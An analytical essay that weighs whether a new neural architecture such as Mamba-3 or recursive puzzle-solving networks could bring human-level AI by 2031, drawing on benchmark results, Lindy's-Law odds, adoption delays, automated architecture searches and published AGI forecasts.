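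Subquadratic, a small company in Miami, claims to have removed that limit by reducing the compute needed for the selection as well, so that total compute grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Verdict calls this claim unverified. A former OpenAI researcher said the company's model was "almost surely a sparse attention fine tune" of an existing open model, and the company has since conceded that it did not train the model from scratch. But the data firm Appen tested the model and reported near-perfect retrieval from texts of 6 million and 12 million tokens. Good retrieval at that length shows that the model is useful, but it doesn't prove that compute grows as slowly as Subquadratic says.

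Sparse attention has an advantage over Mamba for exact recall because the model can still select any earlier token. But it has to store all of those tokens, while Mamba's memory stays the same size as the text grows. If sparse attention continues to improve, Mamba will have to compete with transformers that need much less compute on long texts than those in most published comparisons.

### What would count as evidence of a growing lead

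In Gundlach and colleagues' fits, the transformer's gain over the LSTM grew about 3.6-fold for every 100-fold increase in the LSTM's compute. If Mamba-3's gain of 1.2 at about 10²¹ FLOP grew at that rate, it would exceed 4 at 10²³ FLOP and reach about 16 at 10²⁵. A gain of 4 would be easy to detect, but Olmo Hybrid, which uses a different recurrent layer and some attention, had a gain of 1.5 to 2 at just over 10²³ FLOP.

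A convincing test would compare a pure alternative with current transformers, including versions with more efficient attention, over at least three or four orders of magnitude of compute. The researchers would have to tune both designs separately at each size, increase the training text along with model size, and measure exact recall as well as average loss. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) fits one scaling law to ordinary loss and another to a measure of how well a model uses long texts, a method that would help here. If the compute-equivalent gain rose steadily on both measures, and a team with no stake in the design got the same result, that would be a strong sign of another change like the one from LSTMs to transformers.

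A hybrid with such a record would matter just as much for forecasts of human-level AI, although it would extend the transformer rather than replace it. The published comparison of Mamba-3 with the transformer covers only about an eightfold range of compute, which is too narrow to show whether Mamba-3 has such a lead.

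## What benchmark gains say about human-level ability

Even if a lead over the transformer grew with compute, it would bring human-level AI closer only if the tests measured what human-level work requires. The best Mamba-3 model leads the transformer by an average of 2.2 points across seven tests, most of which are short multiple-choice quizzes.

### What the models have to answer

HellaSwag gives a model the start of an everyday scene and four possible continuations. In one item, a woman is outdoors with a bucket while a dog runs around trying to avoid a bath. In the right continuation, she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. In one of the wrong ones, she washes the bucket and blow-dries the dog's head.

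Each PIQA item gives a practical goal and two proposed methods, one right and one wrong. One item is about separating an egg yolk from the white with an empty plastic bottle. The right method is to squeeze the bottle, hold it against the yolk and let go, so that suction pulls the yolk in. The wrong method is to keep pushing instead of letting go.

ARC-Easy consists of school science questions. One is about what would most likely give a person a fever. The right answer is bacteria in the blood, and one of the wrong answers is a leg muscle relaxing after exercise. ARC stands for AI2 Reasoning Challenge, and the benchmark is unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles.

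In these multiple-choice benchmarks, software attaches each option to the question, and the model computes how probable the resulting text is. The model gets the point if the correct option is the most probable, without having to write an answer. This is nearly the same task as predicting the next token, so even a small model that can't hold a conversation can take the test. That makes the benchmarks useful to people who design architectures. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scores well above guessing but well below the maximum, so an improvement can show up in its score.

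### Why nobody can extend the average to "human-level"

Guessing would score about 25 per cent on the four tests with four options (HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and two other science quizzes) and 50 per cent on the two tests with two options (PIQA and WinoGrande). It would score almost nothing on LAMBADA, in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage. The average for guessing over the seven tests is therefore about 29 per cent. The transformer's 55.4 per cent is 38 per cent of the way from guessing to a perfect score, and the best Mamba-3's 57.6 per cent is 41 per cent of the way.

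A perfect score wouldn't amount to human-level AI either. People scored 95.6 per cent in the HellaSwag paper, and OpenAI reported 95.3 per cent for GPT-4 in March 2023. Yet GPT-4 was far from able to do most office work as well as skilled people, and METR later put its time horizon at a few minutes. At the start of 2024, the best system still scored only 33 per cent on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which most people find fairly easy.

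Extrapolating from Mamba's benchmark gains doesn't give a meaningful date for human-level AI. Mamba-3 scored 57.6, which is 1.9 points above Mamba-2. If every new version added as much, reaching 100 would take about 22 more versions, or about 25 years at the pace so far (two new versions in 27 months). Yet GPT-4 came close to the human score on HellaSwag in 2023. Lahoti and colleagues compare small models of equal size, so their scores don't reflect most of what made GPT-4 better.

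The tests also omit most of what a job involves. An accountant who closes the month's books has to find figures in dozens of documents, notice that one is missing, ask somebody for it and check the totals hours later. A HellaSwag item is only a few sentences long. Architecture researchers do test one part of this work, extracting facts from documents, and Mamba-3 without attention does much worse at it than the transformer.

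### Small networks that solve reasoning puzzles

The optimists can make a better argument from ARC-AGI. François Chollet published the first version in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system picks up a new skill. Each task has two or three pairs of small coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one task, the input has two panels side by side, and the output marks the cells that are filled in both. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets credit only if one of two attempts has every cell right. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the first version's hidden tasks scored 97 and 98 per cent.

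In June 2025, Wang, Li and colleagues reported in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* that a network (HRM) with 27 million parameters solved 40.3 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, compared with 34.5 per cent for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2 per cent for Claude 3.7. HRM was trained on about 1,000 puzzle examples and no ordinary text. It has a fast module that works on details and a slow module that updates only after the fast one has taken several steps. The whole network also runs repeatedly on the same puzzle, starting each time from the state in which the previous run ended. Wang and colleagues compare this design to the brain and see it as a possible "transformative advancement toward universal computation". Both modules are made of transformer blocks, so HRM still uses attention, and its novelty is in how the network loops.

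The foundation that runs the benchmark then checked the result, in ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. On 100 hidden tasks HRM scored 32 per cent, and on the harder ARC-AGI-2 it scored 2 per cent. The fall from about 41 per cent on the public tasks isn't a sign of cheating, since with only 100 tasks chance alone can move a score by 9 points in either direction. But when ARC Prize changed one part of the method at a time, the brain-like design turned out to matter little:

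- An ordinary transformer of the same size, put in place of the two modules, came within about 5 points without any tuning.
- Letting the network revise its answer once added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. The benefit came mostly during training. A network that had trained with up to 16 passes did over 15 points better even when it could make only one pass in the test.
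- Training only on the 400 tasks of the test itself, without the 560 other tasks, still gave 31 per cent.

HRM is trained on the demonstration pairs from the test tasks, but not on the answers it has to produce. Each task appears in up to 1,000 rotated, flipped or recoloured variants, and each variant has its own label. In the test, the network receives the label and the new grid but not the demonstrations, so it must already have learned the rule for that label. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the same set-up in later models of this kind, where the learned label is the only link between the demonstrations and the test grid. Such a network has to be trained again before it can attempt a new puzzle.

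Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, got better results with a simpler model, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters. It holds the question, its current answer and a scratchpad of numbers. It updates the scratchpad six times, then updates the answer, and repeats the process. TRM scored 44.6 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Adding layers made it worse at Sudoku, which Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes to a lack of data. According to the paper's summary, TRM scores higher than most large language models, including DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the paper's results also show Grok 4 scoring 66.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-1.

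TRM depends on its labels as heavily as HRM does. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a published copy of TRM fell from 40 per cent to zero when given the wrong labels. Voting over 1,000 variants of each puzzle accounted for 10.75 of the 40 points. Recursion added little in the test, raising the score from 38.25 per cent after the first step to 40.5 after the last. The figure of 7 million parameters also leaves out the labels. Each label has 512 adjustable numbers, so 960 tasks in 1,000 variants would add nearly 500 million parameters.

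In *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid*, Wang and Reid (2026) replaced TRM's transformer blocks with a mixture of Mamba-2 and attention, keeping the number of parameters almost the same. With two attempts, the hybrid solved 45.9 per cent of tasks and the original 43.9, a difference of about eight tasks in 400. With one attempt they were level. The hybrid did worse on hard Sudokus (66.5 per cent against 72.2) and better on mazes (80.6 against 60.8), although the maze scores swung between 6 and 85 per cent during training. This looks much like the language results, with small differences that vary from test to test.

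Plain designs also score surprisingly well if they train on the puzzles they will face. A blog post, *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, reports that an ordinary four-layer transformer, which took two hours and $2 to train and run, scored 27.5 per cent on the public tasks. Nobody seems to have verified that figure. CompressARC, which won an award from ARC Prize, scores 20 per cent with only 76,000 parameters, which start from random values for each puzzle.

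### What BDH-CQ adds

BDH-CQ, from the start-up Pathway, avoids the worst weakness of HRM and TRM. As Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, describe it, the model reads the demonstrations during the test and keeps its parameters fixed. Each demonstration D_t changes a memory S, and the model then reworks an internal state H several times while it consults the finished memory S_K:

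S_t = U(S_(t−1), D_t)

H_(r+1) = F(H_r, S_K)

The first rule has the same general form as Mamba's. The second lets the model compute for longer on a problem without outputting intermediate steps. Because no step depends on a label, BDH-CQ can attempt a puzzle it was not prepared for. With 150 million parameters, it solved 118 of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, or 29.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 25.2 to 34.2.

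That score is lower than TRM's but was harder to achieve. The model is still a specialist, though, trained only on ARC-style puzzles: the official training tasks, several large collections of generated ones, the related ConceptARC set, and private examples. Pathway keeps the training recipe and the exact forms of U and F secret. Engdahl and colleagues also report about 60 per cent on ConceptARC, but because ConceptARC was in the training data, that score is weak evidence of how the model would do on new puzzles.

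The claim that drew most attention was that each task cost about an eleventh as much as with OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna on its low setting, which scores 34.2 per cent (Pathway, 2026). This compares $0.0007 of rented chip time with the roughly $0.008 that OpenAI charges customers, and a price normally has to cover more than chips. Elsewhere in the paper, a run with the same score of 118 cost $0.00265 a task, which would make Luna only about three times as expensive. Luna's score also comes from ARC Prize's hidden tasks, on which HRM scored 9 points lower than on the public ones. Co-authors from outside the company reproduced the 29.5 per cent score, as did Łukasz Kaiser, one of the transformer's inventors, who is among Pathway's investors and advisers.

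Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* suggested that such reasoning "may be the next step toward machines developing human-like intelligence". The company's own experiments are less encouraging. Engdahl and colleagues showed the model how to sort two to four bars by height. It then sorted five almost perfectly, but got only 8 of 24 cases right with seven bars and 1 of 24 with eight. A person who understands "shortest to tallest" can still sort eight bars. The model moved a pattern correctly in all 72 trials and swapped two of its colours in 26, but it never did both at once. However, it learned new colour codes of up to eight pairs from the demonstrations and applied them correctly in all 96 cases, so it can use its memory to learn some rules on the spot.

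### The same puzzles and the best general models

Comparisons with the language models of early 2025 are out of date. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* reports that ARC Prize has verified a score of 98 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52 a task. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on the same benchmark, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Google announced a score of 77.1 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, and newer models have probably passed that.

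ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with interactive environments (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*). The system has to adapt to an unfamiliar environment while acting in it. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

| Test | TRM (%) | A leading general model (%) | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 44.6 | 98 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 97 and 98% for two testers |
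| ARC-AGI-2 | 7.8 | 77.1 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | at least two people solved each task |
| ARC-AGI-3 | not applicable | 62.7 (GPT-6 Astra) | 100% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people on the first version of ARC-AGI, but in March 2026 it scored 0.37 per cent on the third. So even on a test designed to resist memorising, a human-level score didn't carry over when the problem was posed differently. Developers may also train general models on similar puzzles, which would make the 98 per cent score less impressive.

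General models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 then rose from at most 0.5 per cent in March to 62.7 per cent in September. Astra scored 99.9 per cent when OpenAI's own software managed what stayed in its prompt, but ARC Prize treats 62.7 as the comparable figure and doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The rise is a stronger sign that human-level AI is near than anything in the Mamba papers. But outsiders can't tell how much the design contributed, so the rise isn't evidence for new architectures.

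### Narrow solvers and general systems

TRM can only turn one coloured grid into another, while a general model uses the same parameters for grids, contracts and computer programs. Comparing their sizes is therefore misleading. Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that TRM has less than 0.01 per cent of the parameters of the language models it beats, but nearly all of the 671 billion parameters in DeepSeek R1 are there for tasks other than coloured grids.

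A narrow solver isn't always cheaper than a general model. Engdahl and colleagues cite ARC Prize's figures of $1.48 per task for HRM and $1.76 for TRM. These costs are high because both systems first have to train on the test's own tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro costs less than a third as much per task as TRM and solves more than twice as many tasks.

Still, a high score per dollar is informative, because a high score alone doesn't show whether a system found the rule efficiently. With an unlimited budget, a system can generate thousands of candidate answers and pick the most common one. BDH-CQ solves three in ten puzzles using about 0.85 seconds of one chip's time per puzzle, which shows that these puzzles don't require long written reasoning. If a general model could do some of its reasoning this way, its answers would cost less.

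It is still unclear whether that works outside the puzzles. Engdahl and colleagues mention early experiments with 1 to 600 billion parameters in which "Transformer-like scaling laws" apply, but they give no data. Even if they are right, a scaling curve like the transformer's suggests at most a constant-factor saving.

### Whether loss predicts ability when the architecture changes

People who extend trend lines can reasonably reply that, although no single test measures general ability, models that predict text better have usually turned out better at nearly everything else. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared about 30 language models and found a nearly linear relation between how well a model compresses text, which is another way of measuring its loss, and its average score on 12 benchmarks. Scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise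 together, and models that rank higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index have generally been more useful. By this argument, Mamba-3's lower loss is another small step in a direction that has worked so far.

The relation between perplexity and accuracy holds to some extent across architectures. The five designs in the Mamba-3 comparison rank in the same order by perplexity as by average accuracy.

Mamba models with lower perplexity than a transformer still do worse at exact recall. This can happen because perplexity reflects the average loss over all tokens, and few tokens depend on recall.

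Suppose that 2 per cent of the tokens in a text repeat an earlier name or number, and that a model can predict them only by finding the earlier mention. Model A gives each of these tokens a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.105. Model B gives them 0.5, for a loss of 0.693. This raises B's average loss over the whole text by 0.02 × 0.588, or about 0.012, relative to A's. If the loss on the other tokens is around 2.4, B can offset this with a loss half a per cent lower on those tokens. The two models then have the same average loss, but A is far more reliable at looking things up. For comparison, the basic Mamba-3's entire lead over the transformer is a loss difference of 0.015.

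Models with similar loss can also differ in reasoning ability. Mamba-3 solves parity and Mamba-2 fails at it completely, yet language models built on the two designs differ in perplexity by about 1 per cent. A new architecture could be more capable than we would expect from its loss. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi and colleagues (2025) studied transformers that run the same layers several times, a little as HRM does. These did better on reasoning tasks than ordinary transformers with the same perplexity.

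Among transformers, equal loss is a fair sign of similar abilities, probably because similar networks predict the same tokens poorly. Researchers have to check whether this still holds when another operation replaces attention. Loss should be a better guide for hybrids, since a few attention layers restore most of the recall lost without attention. A broad benchmark index measures abilities directly, and a Mamba-based model at the top of one would deserve to be taken as seriously as any transformer. The published comparisons of matched architectures mostly report only loss, a few quiz-style benchmarks, and some tests of recall and state tracking.

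## How long a decisive new architecture would take

Suppose a new architecture had a growing lead over the transformer and improved the abilities that jobs require. It would still bring human-level AI by 2031 only if someone found it soon, showed that it works in large models and persuaded developers to use it. A simple rule gives rough odds for how long the discovery will take, and the transformer's history suggests how long the later steps take.

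### Odds based on the time since the transformer

Scott Alexander estimates the wait for a decisive new architecture by applying Lindy's Law to the nine years since the transformer appeared. Lindy's Law is a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* illustrates the rule with geysers. A visitor who knows only that a geyser last erupted ten minutes ago should expect another eruption soon. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour would be an astonishing coincidence.

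The rule follows from the assumption that the present is a random moment between two events. Let A be the time since the last event and T the whole interval. The share of the interval that has passed, A/T, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The remaining wait is longer than x when T is greater than A + x, which means that the share is below A/(A + x). So

P(wait > x) = A/(A + x)

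The first geyser has a 1 − 10/70, or 86 per cent, chance of erupting within the hour. An advance as large as the transformer, with A = 9, has a 25 per cent chance of arriving within three years, 36 per cent within five and 50 per cent within nine. The chance of waiting more than 27 years is 25 per cent, and the chance of waiting more than 81 is 10 per cent.

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander does the same for an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, and gets a 25 per cent chance within about five years. He points out that people who expect language models to become AGI predict a similar wait. His conclusion is reasonable but limited. On these odds, someone who thinks AI needs another transformer-sized discovery can't rule out getting one by 2031, but should think it will probably take longer.

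### What the odds depend on

The result changes greatly with the choice of the last comparable advance. The dates in the table come from Alexander's list of landmarks.

| Last comparable advance | Years since | Chance of another within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning (2024) | 2 | 71% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 36% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 24% |
| Networks with several layers (1967) | 59 | 8% |

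Alexander offers the rule for cases where we know almost nothing about the process, and here we know a little more. The rule is based on the years since 2017 and leaves out both the many failed attempts to replace the transformer and the earlier gaps between landmarks, which were very uneven. Alexander's list has nothing between 1967 and 2010, then two landmarks within seven years.

Another simple assumption is that such advances arrive at random but at a known average rate. If the rate is one every nine years, the chance of at least one within five years is 1 − e^(−5/9), or 43 per cent, close to the figure from Alexander's rule. But the chance of waiting more than 27 years is 5 per cent, compared with 25 per cent under his rule. Most of the chance his rule gives to such a long wait therefore comes from not knowing how often such advances occur.

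Alexander's rule also gives a year with few researchers the same weight as a year with many. A review by Epoch AI, which uses forecasts from 2022, describes a more complex model with the same problem. The model treats AI research as a series of failed trials, and its estimate depends on whether a trial is a calendar year or a year of one researcher's work.

Suppose the number of researchers looking for new architectures has doubled every three years since 2017 and will keep doing so. If A and x measure their total work instead of calendar time, the median wait drops from nine years to 2.7, and the chance of success within five years rises from 36 to 71 per cent. The growth rate is made up, but the example shows how much the choice between work and calendar time matters. Alexander answers that discoveries also get harder as a field matures, which usually cancels out the growth in researchers.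 Because AI research has grown unusually fast, he treats Lindy's Law as an upper bound on the wait.

However, having more AI researchers doesn't necessarily mean that more people are looking for new architectures, because large laboratories have little reason to risk much on alternatives while scaling works. One trader who had bet against transformers in a prediction market sold because they expected researchers to mostly stop working on architectures and improve reinforcement learning instead.

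One advance as large as the transformer might not be enough. The transformer has not yet produced human-level AI after nine years, even with enormous growth in compute and better training methods. If two more advances of that size are needed, and they come every nine years on average, the chance of getting both within five years is about 11 per cent. Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that most researchers who work on language models underestimate what a future paradigm could do. If he is right, the missing discovery may be much larger than the transformer, and the transformer's date is a poor guide to when to expect it. But the next advance could build on what developers have learned since 2017, so a smaller one might be enough.

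### From a paper to widespread use

Alexander's odds concern the discovery. The effects come later, after someone has proved the design in a large model and developers have adopted it.

| Stage | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| First paper | June 2017 | December 2023 |
| Test in a large model | GPT-3, May 2020 | Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter comparison, 2024 |
| Wide use | ChatGPT, November 2022 | In hybrids, starting with Jamba in 2024 |

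The transformer took almost three years to go from its first paper to GPT-3, and another two and a half to reach the general public. Mamba went through similar stages in about a year. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) dates the Jamba hybrid to 2024, so a commercial developer was using Mamba layers within months of the Mamba paper. Developers already had the data, chips and training methods that the transformer's first users had to assemble. But Mamba's stages were also easier to reach, because a Mamba model with 8 billion parameters is far smaller than GPT-3, which has 175 billion, and the hybrids still depend on attention. Almost three years after the Mamba paper, no leading general model is known to work without attention.

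In Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), 19 forecasters gave a 98 per cent chance that transformers would still lead on 1 January 2027. Two researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, made a bet about the same date. Traders in a Manifold market that copies the bet, *Is attention all you need?*, put the chance at 64 per cent in April 2026. The Manifold question refers to a "Transformer-like" model, and traders may disagree about whether a hybrid counts. A similar Metaculus question, *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020), stood at 94 per cent for December 2025.

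### What slows a new design down

A new architecture has to run well on chips that suit the old one. AI chips are fastest at multiplying large matrices, which is most of what a transformer does, and programmers have spent years tuning software for attention. Compute-equivalent gain is measured in arithmetic operations, but a developer pays for hours of chip time. If a new design needs 1.2 times less compute but performs operations at 80 per cent of the transformer's speed, its real gain is 1.2 × 0.8, or 0.96, so it costs slightly more than the transformer. A design with the best Mamba-3's estimated gain breaks even at 83 per cent of the transformer's speed.

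Chip makers have good reason to design for the models their customers already run. An architecture that needs different hardware may therefore have to wait for a new generation of chips, which nobody will build without evidence that the architecture is worth it.

Some gains also appear only at large amounts of compute. Suppose a new design is half as efficient as the transformer at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but its relative efficiency grows as fast as the transformer's did over the LSTM, about 3.6-fold for every 100-fold increase in compute. It would be 1.8 times as efficient as the transformer at 10²⁰ FLOP and 6.5 times as efficient at 10²². A researcher who tested it only at 10¹⁸ FLOP would discard a very good design. Gundlach and colleagues think that scale-dependent improvements have helped developers with the most compute more than smaller ones. Small groups also have trouble discovering that their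 own designs have such an advantage, because they lack the compute for large tests.

Even a proven design may not be worth adopting at once. A reader on Astral Codex Ten gave the example of a model that keeps learning while people use it. A company that releases a new model every few months has less need for such a model, and each customer's copy would have to start learning again after every upgrade. Technologies can also stop improving because nobody pays for the next generation. According to Astral Codex Ten, airspeed records rose through three or four generations of engines, then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because there was too little economic or political demand for anything faster.

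### Whether plentiful compute shortens the delay

The cost of repeating GPT-3's training supports Alexander's point that a new design would no longer have to wait for developers to build up compute. Training GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. That much compute now costs roughly $200,000, which a start-up could pay. Training the 7-billion-parameter Olmo Hybrid, which is based on a non-profit institute's model, took about three quarters as much compute.

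At the same price, a run of 10²² FLOP costs about $7,000. The imaginary design above would show a 6.5-fold gain at that size. Researchers would need many such runs to tune both designs fairly, but a university group with some funding could afford the total. A gain like the transformer's should therefore be much easier to detect now than in 2017, unless the new design starts out far worse than the old one.

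Proving the architecture in a large model might then take one year instead of three. Developers would still have to adapt their later training and their software, as they did before ChatGPT. A five-year forecast depends heavily on the delay between the discovery and human-level AI. If the delay is one year, the discovery must come within four years, and Alexander's rule gives that a 4/13 chance, or 31 per cent. With a three-year delay the chance is 18 per cent, and a five-year delay leaves no time for the discovery.

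Those figures hold only if the discovery is enough. If we give that an even chance, they fall to about 15 and 9 per cent. They also leave out the possibility that the decisive design already exists in a paper whose importance hardly anyone has noticed, as the transformer did in 2017. An existing design would remove most of the wait for discovery. But there is no particular reason to think Mamba is such a design, since researchers have given it far more attention than most alternatives.

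### Automated searches for better designs

The odds would also change if AI systems could find architectures faster than people do. Xu and colleagues report that ASI-Arch, the system that found 105 designs better than DeltaNet, first tested each design in a very small model, with 20 million parameters and a billion tokens of training text. Of the 1,773 designs, 1,350 beat DeltaNet at that size, which suggests that the baseline was easy to beat. About 150 of them went on to a test with 340 million parameters, and 105 passed. The researchers then trained five of these with 1.3 billion parameters.

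At that size, the five designs beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the tests used in the search, but by only 0.29 points on other tests. The best design gained 1.52 and 0.25 points, respectively. Some of these differences could be due to chance. Gated DeltaNet, which large developers have adopted, scored below the older DeltaNet in the same comparison, largely because it did 6.6 points worse on one test.

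The number of successful designs grew almost in proportion to the number of experiments, and Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that more compute reliably leads to more discoveries. But a design counted as successful if it beat a fixed baseline, so the number can rise without any one design being much better. The system took about half of its ideas from a collection of some 100 papers written by humans. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports a search with the same 1,773 rounds and 105 designs, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

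A newer experiment used far fewer attempts. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) gave the problem to 16 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each copy received a different scientific background, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems, and kept private notes, but all of them could read the shared results. A scheduling rule chose which copy would propose the next experiment, favouring those whose ideas had recently worked while still giving the others a chance. In 80 rounds, the team trained and tested 63 designs, each with about 150 million parameters.

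The best design, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a second memory to Gated DeltaNet-2, a newer version of Gated DeltaNet. The added memory stores information that is useful regardless of the query. When the two memories' combined prediction is wrong, the added memory is updated first, and the original memory then corrects the remaining error. One agent introduced the extra memory, another changed the size of its corrections, and a third reversed the order of the updates after the earlier order had made retrieval worse.

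With 1.3 billion parameters and equal training compute, the new design did slightly better than Gated DeltaNet-2 on every kind of test:

| Measure | Gated DeltaNet-2 | Context-First DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Common-sense questions (%) | 52.65 | 54.53 |
| Finding facts hidden in filler (%) | 66.86 | 67.29 |
| Retrieval from real documents (%) | 32.52 | 33.41 |

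Perplexity fell by 1.9 per cent. The best Mamba-3 has a perplexity 2.2 per cent lower than Mamba-2, though measured on different text, and Mamba's designers took almost two years to achieve that. So AI agents can probably already produce the kind of gain seen between successive versions of Mamba. However, the comparison doesn't include a transformer, and the advantage at finding hidden facts shrank from 4 points at 150 million parameters to 0.4 at 1.3 billion.

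Different backgrounds seemed to help. A search without them stopped improving after its 22nd round, and its best design had about half the combined score of the full team's. The difference could partly be luck, since each arrangement apparently had only one complete run.

By the usual rule of thumb, training all 63 small models took about 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly as much as one of the largest Mamba-3 tests. Small experiments therefore take little enough compute for AI agents to run many of them. But both searches could miss a design whose advantage appears only with scale. At the size of ASI-Arch's first test, the imaginary design above would be little more than a quarter as efficient as the transformer, and the search would drop it. Both systems also reject slow designs. ASI-Arch stopped any training run that was more than twice as slow as the baseline, and Liu and colleagues allowed at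 most 1.2 times the baseline's training time. These limits are a sensible way to save money, but they favour designs that suit existing chips.

An improvement as large as the one from the LSTM to the transformer would probably still show up in small-scale tests, because the transformer was already almost eight times as efficient as the LSTM in tiny models. Neither search found an improvement close to that size.

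### How much AI speeds up research

AI might speed up other research work besides architecture search. In an August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, collects estimates of how much AI speeds up programming. In Anthropic's surveys of its own staff, the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 times with a model from September 2025 to 4 times with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The staff probably overestimate it, and the earlier figure came from particularly heavy users. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate for all AI research labour, not just programming, was 1.7 times.

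Faster programming doesn't make experiments finish sooner. In Tadepalli's formula, where progress also depends on experimental compute, a 1.7-fold increase in effective labour with no extra compute makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. The 1.9-fold acceleration that METR found at Anthropic suggests a larger effect, although AI probably didn't cause all of it. If the search for architectures became 1.3 to 1.9 times as fast, the chance of a transformer-sized discovery within four years would rise from 31 per cent to between 37 and 46 per cent, which is a meaningful increase but still leaves the discovery less likely than not.

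Much larger speed-ups would require AI that can also judge which ideas are worth a big experiment, a skill the AI Futures Project calls research taste. It cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at such judgements, on tasks where the answer can be checked. Checking an idea for a new architecture takes a large training run, which would still be necessary even if the AI had good judgement.

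### What published forecasts assume

The AI Futures Project's main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using it. According to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update changed the group's forecasts only slightly. The group assumes that development goes as fast as is technically possible, so regulation or a voluntary slowdown would delay the milestone beyond the forecast dates.

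A simplified version of the group's model shows where such a date comes from. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes programming twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean a 20-fold speed-up. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes log₂(19), or 4.2, doublings and about 21 months, ending in the spring of 2028. The same calculation gives 2029 if the present speed-up is only 1.2-fold, and 2030 if it is 1.04-fold.

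An Automated Coder needs to replace only programmers, so it would not be human-level AI. But in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, gave a 60 per cent chance that AI far beyond the best humans would follow within three years.

Other forecasts use different definitions and reach very different dates:

| Forecast | What it predicts | Estimate | Role of new architectures |
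|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo, 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 | Part of general software progress |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI better than top professionals in non-physical jobs | Median 2050, if before 2100 | Left to each expert's judgement |
| Metaculus and Manifold combined, cited in 2025 | AGI, with varying definitions | 50% by 2030 | Left to each forecaster's judgement |
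| Insight-based model, reviewed by Epoch AI | AGI or AI with a comparably large impact | 8% by 2050 | Counts major discoveries |

The AI Futures model has no separate input for architecture. A gain like Mamba-3's would count as a small part of the yearly improvement in software, which also includes better data and training methods. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wondered whether the model should instead include a yearly chance that a new paradigm changes the pace of progress. He thought current systems were most plausibly limited in continual learning and in learning from less data, and that both might be only a few years from human level. But he doubted that a dramatic speedup in AI research required either. He expected such paradigm shifts to come soon after the speedup, so on this view AI that automates research would find the new architecture.

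The insight-based model is the only one in the table that counts discoveries directly. It estimates what share of the necessary insights researchers have already found, then assumes that new ones keep arriving at the average rate since 1945. A steady rate is doubtful if AI speeds up research or the easy discoveries are gone. Epoch AI's staff gave the model just 3 per cent of the weight in their average of such models. It counts only discoveries at least as important as the LSTM, so it would include the transformer but not a new version of Mamba that scores two points higher.
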